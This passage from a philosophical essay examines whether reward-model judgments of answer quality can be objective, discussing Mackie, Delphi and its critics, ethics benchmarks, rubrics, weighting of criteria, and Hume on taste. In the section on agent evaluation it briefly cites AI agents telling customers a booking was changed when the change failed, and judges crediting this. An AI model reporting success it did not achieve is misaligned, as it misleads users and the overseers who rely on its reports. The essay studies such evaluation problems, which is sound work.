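Mackie's other main argument is that objective values would be very strange. If A were objectively better, that fact would give everyone a reason to prefer A, including people who wanted nothing that A offered. Facts about weight or temperature don't do this. People would also need some special faculty to detect objective values. The connection between these values and an answer's ordinary features would be puzzling too. For example, it would be unclear how stating a poisonous dose makes an answer worse, if "worse" means more than that the dose kills people and nobody wants that.

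Naturalists deny that values have this strange authority. They think someone may know that A is better and not care, just as someone may know that smoking is unhealthy and keep smoking. Philosophers are split on whether moral judgement must motivate the person who makes it, with 41.0 percent in the PhilPapers survey favouring the view that it must and 39.3 percent the view that it need not. But a naturalist who says it need not has to accept that "A is better" may give some people no reason to choose A, which many realists consider too large a concession.

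The other reply is that values have "companions in guilt", meaning other ideas that face the same objection. Mackie used the phrase and thought this was his opponents' best line of argument. The eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price had argued that if experience can't account for moral ideas, it can't account for ideas such as number and necessity either. Mackie answered that empiricists could explain most of Price's examples in other ways.

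Terence Cuneo developed a version of this argument in 2007 that is harder to dismiss, because it concerns norms of evidence. Suppose blood tests show that a dose damages children's livers. A doctor who sees the results has a reason to believe that the dose is dangerous, whether or not she wants to. This reason has the same authority that Mackie found odd. If its oddness shows that there are no objective values, it should also show that there are no reasons for belief, and then nobody has any reason to believe the error theory.

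Comparing answers for a reward model often requires deciding which one the evidence supports better. Anyone who says that judgments of quality are merely subjective, but that some answers are objectively better supported than others, must explain why the two kinds of judgment differ.

Mackie's defenders have offered several answers. One is that reasons for belief depend on the aim of believing what is true, much as reasons to castle depend on playing chess. Thomas Kelly objected that evidence seems to give people reasons even on matters where they have no such aim. Someone who hoped not to learn how a film ends still has a reason to believe the ending a stranger reveals to her. Jonas Olson has defended a more promising answer, which treats evidential support as a descriptive relation. An error theorist can then accept that the blood tests make it likely that the dose is dangerous, while denying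 that anyone *ought* to believe what is likely. Bart Streumer accepts an error theory about all normative judgements, including those about belief, and adds that nobody can fully believe it.

Olson's answer weakens Cuneo's argument considerably, but it leaves the error theorist unable to say that people should follow the evidence, except relative to some aim. Someone who accepts this can keep the argument from oddness. But most people who call quality subjective think that everyone should follow the evidence about doses, whatever their aims, so they need another argument. Even if the companions reply succeeds, it only removes an objection and doesn't show that there are facts about which poem is better, let alone what they are.

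### What training can reach

Even if there are facts about which answers are better, a reward model that learns from comparisons gets information about them only from the judges' choices. Its agreement with the judges therefore supports limited conclusions about which answers are better.

In the earlier example, 69 judges in 100 choose answer A. A may be better, with each judge having a 69 percent chance of recognising this, or B may be better, with each judge having only a 31 percent chance of recognising that. In both cases about 69 judges choose A, so the training data and the reward model are the same. Collecting a million more comparisons from such judges would make the 69 percent figure more precise without showing which case is real. Comparisons that the developers held back from training don't help either, because they come from the same judges.

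Comparisons can also fail to show which standard the judges used. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir note in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, would both say that killing four people is worse than killing one. They could disagree, though, about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save four.

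Sekatskaya argues that the judges' errors matter a great deal in practice. She says evaluators usually aren't experts in ethics and struggle to assess complex arguments, so training rewards neat formatting and a confident tone instead of what she calls "normative ground truth". This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong, since the answers people approve of may often be the better ones.

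Meeting Hume's complaint here would require the evaluative premise that the judges are reliable about value. A developer could hire philosophers or doctors, but then she would need the premise that they are reliable. Judgements about the dose can be checked independently, because toxicologists can measure what the medicine does without asking anyone which answer they like. There is no obvious equivalent for value. People can expose mistakes by looking for inconsistencies in their judgements, considering new cases and arguing, but each of these methods relies on further evaluative judgements.

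Street has argued that the difficulty is deeper for realists. Evolution shaped people's basic evaluative attitudes by favouring those that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. It would have done so whether or not the attitudes matched any independent facts, so a match would be a remarkable coincidence. David Enoch replies that it would be no great coincidence if survival is good, since evolution would then have pushed people towards valuing something good. Street answers that this uses an evaluative belief to justify evaluative beliefs. Realists point out that people can't show that their eyesight is reliable without using their senses either.

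There could still be facts about value, even if this argument is right. A certain lake held a definite number of fish at noon on a certain day in 1400, though nobody will ever know that number. The limit on training also applies to subjects other than value. A reward model that learned about doses only from parents' preferences would have no access to toxicology, but there would still be a safe dose. The argument shows that agreement with judges can't establish that a verdict is objectively correct, whatever is true about value.

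This argument has less force against theories that tie value to people. If "better" means what people would prefer when informed and impartial, then giving judges more time and information and removing their personal stake brings their choices closer to the preferences that make a verdict true. Developers can do some of this, but they still have to guess how far their judges are from being fully informed and impartial.

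### The dispute over Delphi

These questions became a practical controversy in October 2021, when researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. Delphi resembled a reward model in that it learned from people's judgements and had a mode that chose the more acceptable of two actions. Other researchers later used it to steer reinforcement learning agents in text-based stories towards social norms.

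*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdworker judgements that the researchers compiled from existing datasets. Delphi called helping a friend "good" and helping a friend spread fake news "bad". It called killing a bear "wrong", but "okay" if the aim was to save a child. A revised version of the paper reports that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time" on examples outside its training data, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 when given no examples to guide it.

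Here "correct" means agreement with crowdworkers. The 92.8 percent matches the average of two results, 91.2 and 94.3 percent, from tests in which three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible and the majority decided. When Delphi sorted actions into good, bad and a matter of personal discretion, its agreement with the recorded labels fell to 80.4 percent. Delphi also accepted genocide "if it creates jobs" and rated drum practice okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Calling these answers mistakes doesn't require a theory of value, because the crowdworkers would hardly have endorsed them.

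#### The critics' objections

Talat, Blix and colleagues replied a month after Delphi's release in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that Delphi could at best mimic the population that supplied its data, and noted that the annotators were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States in the source datasets that described them. Some of the data didn't concern morality, such as the judgement that it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy. They also rejected the claim that Delphi was purely descriptive, because a system that responds to a description of an action with "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its makers intend.

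Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging moral judgements. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because the ox has a single weight that people can check and morality has no such answer. They add that the average moral judgement often just reflects the majority's view, citing widespread prejudice against Roma people in Europe and past acceptance of slavery in the United States. In their view, societies develop their ethics through debate and dissent, and a model that outputs verdicts leaves no room for either.

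The critics' examples fit awkwardly with their claim about category. If the majority is wrong about the Roma, there seems to be something for it to be wrong about, unless the critics mean, as a quasi-realist would, to condemn the prejudice without claiming any independent fact. A realist can agree that morality can't be measured with a scale and still insist that slavery was wrong when most people accepted it. The examples do show that the average can't be trusted, whether or not there are moral facts. Each guess at the ox's weight equals the true weight plus an error that all the guessers share plus an individual error. Averaging many guesses removes the individual errors but leaves the shared one. Weighing the ox reveals that shared error, but there is no comparable measurement to reveal a prejudice common to most of the judges.

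#### The developers' answer

In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They said that treating the majority's opinions as binding would require further arguments, which they didn't offer, and that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a survey reports what share of a country's people disapprove of something, whereas Delphi printed "it's wrong" with no mention of who thought so.

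Jiang and colleagues did not take sides on whether morality is objective. They based Delphi on a procedure that John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher collects many people's judgements about cases and looks for the principles behind them. If there are objective moral truths, they suggested, combining many judgements might approach them, as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If morality is a human construction, the same procedure describes what it is constructed from. To the objection that conflicting judgements can't yield a consistent ethics, they replied that science also starts from conflicting data, and that moral philosophers routinely begin with inconsistent intuitions and revise them.

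That last answer is right, but it describes work that Delphi didn't do. Rawls later held that theorists must "work from both ends", using principles of justice to correct common judgements and common judgements to correct the principles. Like the ox example, the marble analogy works only if the guessers' errors aren't biased in the same direction.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against one outside standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They paired each of 38 rights from the Declaration with 213 social identities and counted an error whenever Delphi failed to agree that a group had a right. Delphi erred in 1.3 percent of cases, most often for poor and homeless people and others of low social status. Further training on about 78,000 selected user queries, newly labeled by crowdworkers, cut this to 0.68 percent. This test can expose a prejudice that the crowd shares, which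 a test against the crowd's own labels can't. But it measures correctness relative to the Declaration, which the researchers acknowledge not everyone accepts.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the final version of the work in a scientific journal in 2025, as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. The paper presents Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and says that most of the training judgements came from educated white crowdworkers. It still reports the figure of 92.8 percent, but now as the rate at which Delphi's predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers". GPT-4 reached 79.5 percent on the same measure. Jiang and colleagues also say that they release the judgements without necessarily endorsing them as correct. In terms of the four readings of a score, they moved from language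 that suggested a plain verdict to an explicit forecast, which their evidence had supported from the start.

#### Whether a benchmark needs moral facts

LaCroix and Luccioni argued more generally that a benchmark for ethics is impossible if moral realism is false, because there would be no ground truth. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a way of scoring systems against it, so a benchmark for ethics needs correct answers to compare with. Anyone who builds one therefore assumes that there are moral facts and that people have access to them, and both assumptions are controversial.

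LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A developer could score a car's decisions by how closely they match the public's answers. LaCroix and Luccioni object, as Hume would, that these answers imply nothing about what the car *should* do.

However, even if realism is false, there could still be a ground truth. Relativists, constructivists and ideal-observer theorists all give conditions under which evaluative claims are true, and a developer could in principle try to test a system against them. She could also test it against a published code, as long as she says so. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if realism is true, no dataset can cover all the rare situations that a system will meet. That is a serious limitation, but it applies equally to tests of medical knowledge, and people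 still learn something from those.

They recommend saying "values" instead of "ethics", because values are "unambiguously relative" and the word prompts people to ask whose values a system follows. The advice is useful if "values" means what particular people care about, but a realist would not accept that what is *valuable* is relative in the same way.

### Choosing assumptions by the harm they could do

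Developers have to make decisions before this dispute is settled. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, proposes that they choose their assumption about moral facts by considering how much harm it would do if it were false. Since nobody can reliably establish whether there are moral facts, Worley thinks designers should prefer the assumption least likely to make them trust a safety method that fails. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with broad abilities, trusting such a method could be catastrophic, while wrongly rejecting a sound one mostly causes delay.

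The paper illustrates this with Alice, who wants to eat cake and wants nobody else to have any, and Bob, who feels the same about pie. Both can have what they want. Suppose there are no moral facts, but a system treats the Golden Rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", as one. The rule implies that Alice shouldn't eat cake, since she doesn't want others to eat it, and that Bob shouldn't eat pie for the same reason. Both lose out because the system relies on a moral fact that doesn't exist.

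Then suppose the Golden Rule *is* a moral fact, but the system assumes there are none. It looks for a rule that people share and finds that Alice and Bob both care about fairness. Following fairness will sometimes break the Golden Rule, but often it won't. Worley thinks this error is less dangerous, because moral facts might still affect the system by shaping what people value. A system that stays undecided does best, because it can start from shared human norms and change course if it learns more. Worley therefore recommends scepticism, by which he means leaving open whether there are moral facts.

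The argument depends on how Worley measures harm. In each case the harm is that people don't get what they value, and he says a system needn't follow moral facts that contradict human preferences. A realist who thinks whole societies have wanted terrible things would measure harm differently. The example also makes the anti-realist's error look small, because fairness happens to be close to the Golden Rule. If everyone in the example had shared a prejudice, a system that adopted shared norms would have adopted the prejudice.

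A version of Worley's advice is sound for the people who describe a reward model's scores, because they make assumptions about moral facts even though the model makes none. If a developer labels a score "predicted preference of these judges" and there turn out to be facts about which answers are better, she has claimed too little, but users can still disagree with the judges. If she labels it "objectively better" and the judges were wrong, a parent may trust the tidy answer that recommends an overdose. But the language model will learn to produce whatever scores well, whichever label she uses, so she still has to decide which standard the scores should follow.

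## Setting the criteria and judging by them

A developer who has chosen a standard can often find out whether an output meets it, whether or not she believes there are facts about value. Suppose a growers' association counts an apple as first grade if it is at least 65 millimetres wide and has no bruises. An inspector who puts a bruised apple in the first-grade crate has made a mistake, and a colleague can prove it by pointing to the bruise.

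Urmson's *On Grading* (1950) compared "good" with labels of this kind. Calling an apple "first grade" isn't quite the same as describing it as "65 millimetres wide", because the grade ranks the apple. But where people share the criteria, the apple's features determine whether the grade is right.

Mackie accepted this too, although he thought that all moral judgements were false. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, quotes Mackie's remark that once standards are determinate enough, how well something meets them is "an objective matter, a matter of truth and falsehood". Mackie allowed such evaluations in art and morals as well, and denied only that any standard has authority over people regardless of what they want.

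So a sceptic about value can say that answer A beats answer B on a given rubric and mean it literally. A critic who rejects the rubric must still accept this if the scoring is correct, but she doesn't have to accept that A is simply better.

### Good of its kind

Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) compares "good" with "big". A big flea isn't a big animal, so nobody can identify a big flea by checking separately that it is a flea and that it is big. Separate checks do work for "red". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn in this way that it is a good car. Geach concluded that a thing can be good or bad only as a particular kind of thing, and that people need to know what it is before they can judge it.

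The phrase "the better output" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify a standard. Geach thought that "thing" and "event" are too empty to supply one, and "output" is hardly more informative. The same text may be a good summary and a bad apology. The prompt usually shows whether the user wanted a drug dose, a joke or a poem, but not always. For example, a user who writes that her father has died may want condolences or advice about the funeral.

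Some of Geach's opponents argued that "good" can't mainly describe things, because a good knife and a good stomach have such different features. Geach replied with an analogy from arithmetic. Squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it, so no single multiplier gives the square of every number, yet "the square of" is neither ambiguous nor a matter of taste. Similarly, the features that "good" picks out depend on the kind of thing it is applied to.

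Many philosophers agree that "good" often works like this but doubt that it always does, since people also say that pleasure is good without seeming to leave out a noun. Geach's account is also more convincing for instruments than for poems. Anyone who knows that a hygrometer measures humidity knows roughly what makes one good, but a person can know what a poem is without knowing whether a neat rhyme is worth more than a joke.

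Hare separated the meaning of "good" from the criteria for using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that to call X a good F is to tell someone choosing an F to choose X, and that the phrase also comes to describe X where people agree on standards for Fs. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* explains that he wanted to show how people of different cultures and generations could discuss morality. In one of his examples, a missionary calls gentle people good, while the cannibals he visits apply their word for "good" to people who collect many scalps. On Hare's view, the two sides disagree about whom to commend, whereas if the criteria were the meaning, they would be talking about different things.

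Geach rejected the idea that "good" is primarily a word for recommending. Someone can call a man a good burglar without recommending him, and a person with no interest in cricket can explain what makes a good pitch for batting. On both Geach's account and the one he rejected, people can check a verdict once they have agreed on a standard. Geach's account is useful when two developers' rubrics differ because they are judging an answer as different kinds of thing, one as an entry in a medical reference and the other as advice to a frightened parent. Both developers can then be right. The recommending account is useful when they are judging it as the same kind of thing and disagree about which answers to choose.

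Even a single noun can have several standards. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, points out that a "good driver" may be someone who can make a car do whatever he wants, someone who also considers other people's safety, or someone who follows the Highway Code, the official British rules. A skilled driver who frightens pedestrians is good only by the first standard. "Helpful assistant" is similarly ambiguous, so a developer who asks judges to pick the more helpful answer hasn't yet given them a standard.

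### Where criteria run out or go wrong

Mackie's remark was about standards that are determinate enough, and many aren't. If a rubric asks for a brief answer, a 50-word answer clearly qualifies and a 2,000-word answer clearly doesn't, but there may be no correct verdict on a 180-word answer. The developer can set a limit of 150 words, which makes the verdict easy to check, but she can't defend the claim that "brief" meant 150 words or fewer all along.

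Several vague judgements can be more informative than one. In *Supergrading*, Morreau introduces a method for ranking things using grades that several people award by different standards, and argues that this diversity is an advantage. Suppose one judge accepts answers of up to 100 words as brief, and another accepts up to 200. Each judge alone can only sort answers into two groups, but their combined verdicts show that an answer both accept is shorter than one only the more lenient judge accepts. This works because both are judging length. It would fail if one of them took "brief" to mean "free of digressions".

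Criteria can also conflict. A rubric for the dose question might ask for a short answer that lists every sign that someone should see a doctor. If the list is long, no answer can fully meet both criteria, and a judge who applies each one perfectly still has no overall verdict. Somebody has to decide which criterion takes priority, or how to weigh one against the other.

Finally, the criteria may be wrong. If the official table of safe doses contains a misprint, an answer can match the table and still poison a child. The developer has a reason to correct this criterion because it fails at the purpose she chose it for. A harder case is a criterion that perfectly serves a bad purpose. If a company rewards answers that keep lonely users talking, for example, measuring this more accurately would make the system worse.

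People often discover that a rule is wrong by applying it. Hare describes a learner driver who knows that he must signal before stopping. When a child leaps in front of the car, he keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling, and afterwards he accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Developers do something similar when they rewrite a rubric because an obviously bad answer got full marks. They could tell that the answer was bad, which suggests that the rubric never contained the whole standard they were using.

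### "Rude" and "harmful"

Many rubrics contain words that both describe and evaluate. Calling a remark "rude" gives some information about it and also criticises it. Philosophers call such words "thick", a label Bernard Williams made popular in 1985. They call words like "good" and "ought" "thin" because these describe much less of what a thing is like.

Philippa Foot used "rude" in 1958 to challenge the division between facts and values. She suggested that behaviour is rude, roughly, if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who accepts that a remark did this can't deny that it was rude, so the facts seem to settle an evaluative question. Hare and others replied that the word combines a description with a condemnation, and that a person can accept the description but reject the condemnation. For example, a comedian at a wedding may agree that his joke shows no respect for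 the groom's family and see nothing wrong with that.

John McDowell doubted in 1981 that people could always separate the two parts. If they could, an outsider who didn't share a community's attitudes could learn the descriptive part and predict what else the community would find rude. But silence, a nickname and an early departure can all be rude, and they may have nothing in common that the outsider could recognise without understanding why they offend. Defenders of the two-part view can answer that the descriptive part is merely complicated, and that people learn many complicated patterns without being able to define them.

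A reward model looks like McDowell's outsider: it has no concern for anyone's dignity, but it may still learn to predict which remarks judges will call rude. This gives some support to the view that there is a pattern to learn. However, the model learned it from people who do have that concern, and success with familiar remarks doesn't show that it would handle a new kind of insult. A developer who thinks the descriptive and evaluative parts of "rude" are separable can try to replace the word with a list of checkable features, such as slurs and mockery. If McDowell is right, any such list will miss cases, and she will need judges who understand the point of the word.

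The word "harmful" raises the same difficulty, but here it is easier to overlook. A laboratory can confirm that a tenfold overdose damages the liver, but whether a joke about someone's accent harms him depends partly on what counts as a harm and whether he has a claim to protection from it. Hare made a similar point about telling learner drivers to avoid causing "avoidable inconvenience". He said that "inconvenience" is a value-word, and that the instruction is empty until detailed teaching has shown the learner which situations count. If a rubric's only instruction is "penalise harmful answers", the judge still has to decide which answers count as harmful.

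### Criteria in current reward models

The instructions for a generative reward model can include general principles, such as "choose the less harmful answer". Expert checklists are more specific. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with points for what an answer should contain and deductions for what it shouldn't.

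Researchers can derive a rubric from results instead of writing one. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. An agent may politely tell a customer that it has changed a booking when the change failed. A judge that reads only the conversation can easily mark this as a success.

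Quinn and colleagues used records of agents attempting tasks with known outcomes. Some were customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, where a program had checked whether the database ended in the required state. The others were shopping tasks from WebShop, where a program had scored how well the purchase matched the customer's request. A search procedure proposed rubrics in plain English, compared the judge's verdicts under each rubric with the outcomes, revised the wording in response to mistakes, and kept the rubric whose verdicts agreed best. The researchers then tested that rubric on new tasks without showing the judge the outcomes. They used the same small language model as agent and judge, and never retrained it.

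On τ-bench, the judge with this rubric passed 11.5 percent of the failed attempts, compared with 17.3 percent for a judge with generic hand-written criteria. Quinn and colleagues describe this as "roughly half as often", but it is a reduction of about a third. The whole difference between the two judges on that test comes from three attempts, so the lower rate of false passes is no more secure than the difference in overall agreement, which wasn't statistically significant. On WebShop, the judge with the new rubric ranked purchases slightly better, but the generic judge's scores were closer to the true ones.

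The design is more instructive than these results because it separates criteria that define success from criteria that are evidence of it. In the customer-service task, "The database contains the new booking" defines success. "The tool reported no error before the agent confirmed the change" would only be evidence of success, and researchers can find out how good that evidence is by checking the database. For the dose question, they can check criteria against toxicology. There is nothing comparable to check a rubric for poems against unless someone first decides what a successful poem is.

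#### Keeping correctness apart from preference

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built RewardAgent, which adds correctness checks to a reward model trained on human preferences. They were concerned that such models may prefer a long, well-written answer that contains factual errors or ignores part of the user's request.

A language model first reads the request and decides which checks it needs. For the factual check, the system finds the claims on which two answers differ, turns the differences into questions, gathers evidence and scores each answer. To check whether an answer follows instructions, such as a limit on length, the system writes a short program for each requirement and runs it on the answer. It then adds up the results:

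r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the answer, r_RM is the preference score, each a_i is the result of one check, and λ and the w_i are weights. Peng and colleagues compared RewardAgent with the preference model inside it on pairs of answers in which the better one was known. They built one of the test sets, IFBench, which has 444 pairs. In each pair, one answer meets every requirement and the other breaks at least one.

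| Test | Preference model alone | RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, normal | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| RM-Bench chat, hard | 34.6% | 60.2% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 51.9% | 68.2% |
| IFBench, one broken requirement | 59.5% | 78.0% |

The 34.6 percent is worse than guessing, so the preference model usually favoured the wrong answer on those pairs. Removing the factual check lowered RewardAgent's accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.1 to 54.0 percent, and removing the instruction check lowered its accuracy on IFBench from 75.5 to 60.4 percent. Each check therefore seems to work as intended.

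The two checks aren't equally objective. A program can count words almost without error, but the factual check relied by default on what a language model had learned in training, so it can repeat that model's mistakes. Using a search engine instead slightly lowered the overall score, from 72.5 to 70.3 percent, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material.

The formula also leaves open how much correctness should count relative to preference. Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1 and mention that others could choose differently. Since nobody has verified the weights, a system can verify each fact and still rank a false answer first. Suppose a charming but false answer gets 0.9 for preference and 0 for factuality, and a dull but true one gets 0.3 and 1. With equal weights, the true answer wins by 1.3 to 0.9. If the developer doubles the weight on preference, the false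 answer wins by 1.8 to 1.6.

### Two sets of weights

A fuller example makes the problem plain. Suppose judges agree on the following scores out of 10 for two answers to a parent's question about a fever:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Answer B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

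A wins under the first weights with 6.3 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 7.7, and B wins under the second with 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 7.5. Both verdicts are correct relative to their weights, and studying the two answers further could not reveal an error in either verdict.

The exact weights matter less than the example may suggest. A leads by 2 points on accuracy and trails by 3 on clarity and 4 on warmth, so it wins when twice the weight on accuracy exceeds three times the weight on clarity plus four times the weight on warmth. If the weights add up to 1, A wins whenever accuracy gets more than two thirds, and B wins whenever it gets less than 0.6. Between those values, the result depends on how the developer divides the rest between clarity and warmth. Two people who give accuracy 0.7 and 0.8 will therefore agree about this pair. They can check how many of their verdicts depend on the disagreement before they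 try to resolve it.

Adding up weighted scores is also a choice. It lets enough warmth make up for any inaccuracy, which is absurd if a low accuracy score means that the answer recommends an overdose. A developer could instead reject every answer below a minimum accuracy score and compare only the rest, but she would then need a reason for the minimum.

### What could justify the weights

Suppose the developer defends giving accuracy a weight of 0.7 by saying that parents will act on the answer and mistakes could injure children. This is a good reason if the weights should protect children. A critic may accept the facts and ask why protection should count for so much more than comfort. The developer can reply with a more general principle about the importance of health, and the critic can ask what supports that. The justifications either continue forever, go in a circle, or stop at something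 the developer doesn't justify by a further standard.

Finlay explains why a standard can't stop the regress by including a demand for obedience. If someone claims that everyone must follow a moral standard M, she can't just mean that people ought to follow M *according to M*, because a defender of any rival standard could say the same. To give M authority over everyone, she has to say that people ought to follow it without qualification, which is the kind of claim error theorists reject. Finlay rejects it too, but he thinks ordinary moral claims can be true without it, because they are about what meets certain standards or serves certain ends.

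The demand for reasons can stop at a purpose. Geach held that the only relevant answer to "Why should I?" appeals to something the questioner wants. Parents who ask about a dose want their child to recover safely, and few would ask why they should want that. A purpose also makes part of the question about weights factual. Researchers could give parents answers that balance accuracy, clarity and warmth differently, ask them to measure out the medicine, and count the errors. If parents misread the accurate but unclear answers, clarity deserves more weight than the developer expected. The method gives no guidance where people's purposes differ, and people using it can criticise a purpose only by appealing to something else its holder wants. Geach thought he could go a little further, because everyone has to choose how to act and so has a reason to care about acting well. But he admitted that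 it is much harder to say what makes a human act good than what makes a knife good.

Agreement is another stopping point. Mackie spoke of "agreed and assumed standards", and if doctors, parents and the developer have all accepted the weights, none of them can easily complain about a verdict that follows from those weights. Their acceptance doesn't bind people who took no part, so it matters who may set the criteria. Groups also agree on bad standards. A school and its pupils might all accept a rubric that rewards long essays, and the essays could still get worse as a result.

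Realists think that the regress can end in facts about value. They hold that the correct weights reflect how much accuracy and warmth really matter, and that a whole profession could be mistaken about this. Such facts, if they exist, would support a verdict even against people who want something else, which purposes and agreements cannot do. It is hard to see how anyone could discover that accuracy deserves a weight of 0.7 and not 0.65, but realists don't have to claim that much precision. They could say that accuracy matters at least twice as much as everything else together when a child's health is at stake, which would be enough to make A the better of these two answers.

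### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose basing the standard for an AI system on its role. They oppose what they call the preferentist approach, which treats people's preferences as the basic measure of their values and tries to build systems that satisfy those preferences. Ordinary reward models fit this description, since their training assumes that a single score explains the judges' choices.

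Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin by arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, using thick concepts such as those discussed above. A judge may choose an answer because it is honest, kind, or merely short, but the record of the choice omits the reason. People may also have values that they can't weigh on a common scale, in which case no score represents them fully. Their preferences change over time and between situations, so it isn't clear which ones an assistant should satisfy when it deals with every part of life. Finally, rational choice theory requires only that preferences be consistent, not that they be acceptable, so it permits a consistent wish to humiliate someone.

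Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, and more specialised systems with criteria for their tasks. They say the people a system affects should negotiate these standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, and nobody would need to combine all of humanity's preferences into one standard.

This would change what developers ask judges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account. If developers ask a judge which answer she prefers, she may mix safety, style and her mood. They could instead ask which answer a careful pharmacist would give, so that she applies a standard that she may not like herself. In the weighting example, a reference service for pharmacists could reasonably use the weights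 that favour A. A service that helps anxious parents decide whether to call a doctor might use the other set, provided that B's lower score for accuracy doesn't reflect a dangerous mistake.

The proposal depends on roles having standards definite enough to apply, and the role of a general assistant is new and contested. Some people think a good assistant does what the user asks, and others think it should tell users when they are making a mistake. Doctors and pharmacists have had centuries to work out what their roles require, and they still argue about it. A role may also be a bad one, and Geach's burglar shows that being good in a role is compatible with being harmful. A system that met every standard for a good propagandist, for example, would be worse than one that failed to meet them.

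Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have an answer to this. They want the affected people to agree on the standards, and those people would presumably refuse to authorise a propagandist. But then the standards get their authority from the agreement, and the role mainly determines what people negotiate about. The preferences that the proposal was meant to replace also return, because what people will agree to depends partly on what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that negotiators have to offer reasons that others can accept, while a judge can click on the answer she likes without giving any reason. This makes negotiated standards easier to defend than a count of clicks, but the negotiators still have to decide how much an assistant's accuracy should count against its warmth.

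## Judging poems, pictures and other matters of taste

Parents who ask about a fever want their child to recover, and that purpose limits how a developer can sensibly weight accuracy against warmth. A request for a short poem gives no similar guidance for judging the two goldfish poems, one in neat couplets and the other looser and funnier, because a reader might want polish, surprise or a laugh. Many people who conclude from this that no verdict on the poems could be wrong still argue about films and admit that they used to have terrible taste in music.

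### Hume's critics

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume first set out the case for leaving everyone's taste alone. A belief can fail to match the world, but a feeling of pleasure doesn't represent anything beyond itself, so a thousand readers can each feel differently about a poem without any of them being wrong. He then pointed out that nobody accepts this when two works differ greatly in merit. Someone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who said a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

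Hume agreed that beauty isn't a quality in objects, but he thought that some qualities in objects are naturally suited to please people, and that a reader may miss them because of some defect in herself. He compared this to the way people take an object's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, not the one a man with jaundice sees. He also used a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

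For Hume, a good critic notices small details, has practice in the art and has compared many works. She sets aside prejudice, including any friendship with the author, and tries to take the position of the audience the work addresses. She also has the good sense to see what a work is for and how its parts serve that end. Few people have all these qualities, and Hume takes the "joint verdict" of those who do as the standard of taste. These critics resemble the ideal observers of later moral philosophy, but they are real people whom a developer could in principle hire.

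The essay also appeals to rules of art and to the test of time, and Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, reports that scholars still disagree about which of these Hume meant as his standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Taste* reads him as holding that the standard consists in good critics' verdicts and isn't something they apply to works. On this reading, rules are secondary to verdicts. Hume says the poet Ariosto pleases readers despite his jumble of serious and comic styles, but that if the jumble itself pleased them, it couldn't be a fault. By the same reasoning, if good critics keep enjoying poems that score badly on a rubric, the developer should change the rubric.

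Hume thought that good critics would sometimes disagree. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person likes concise writing while another likes ornament. Hume called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable", and said that no standard could decide between them. The choice between the two goldfish poems is probably a preference of this kind. Good critics might all reject a third poem with clumsy rhymes, but disagree about these two because some enjoy wit more than polish.

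He also remarked that comedy doesn't transfer easily between countries and ages, which is relevant to the wedding jokes. But he made an exception for morals. He thought a work that presents cruelty or indecency without disapproval has a real defect, however well it suited its first audience. On this view, a demeaning joke is worse because it is demeaning, even if every guest laughs.

### The charge of circularity

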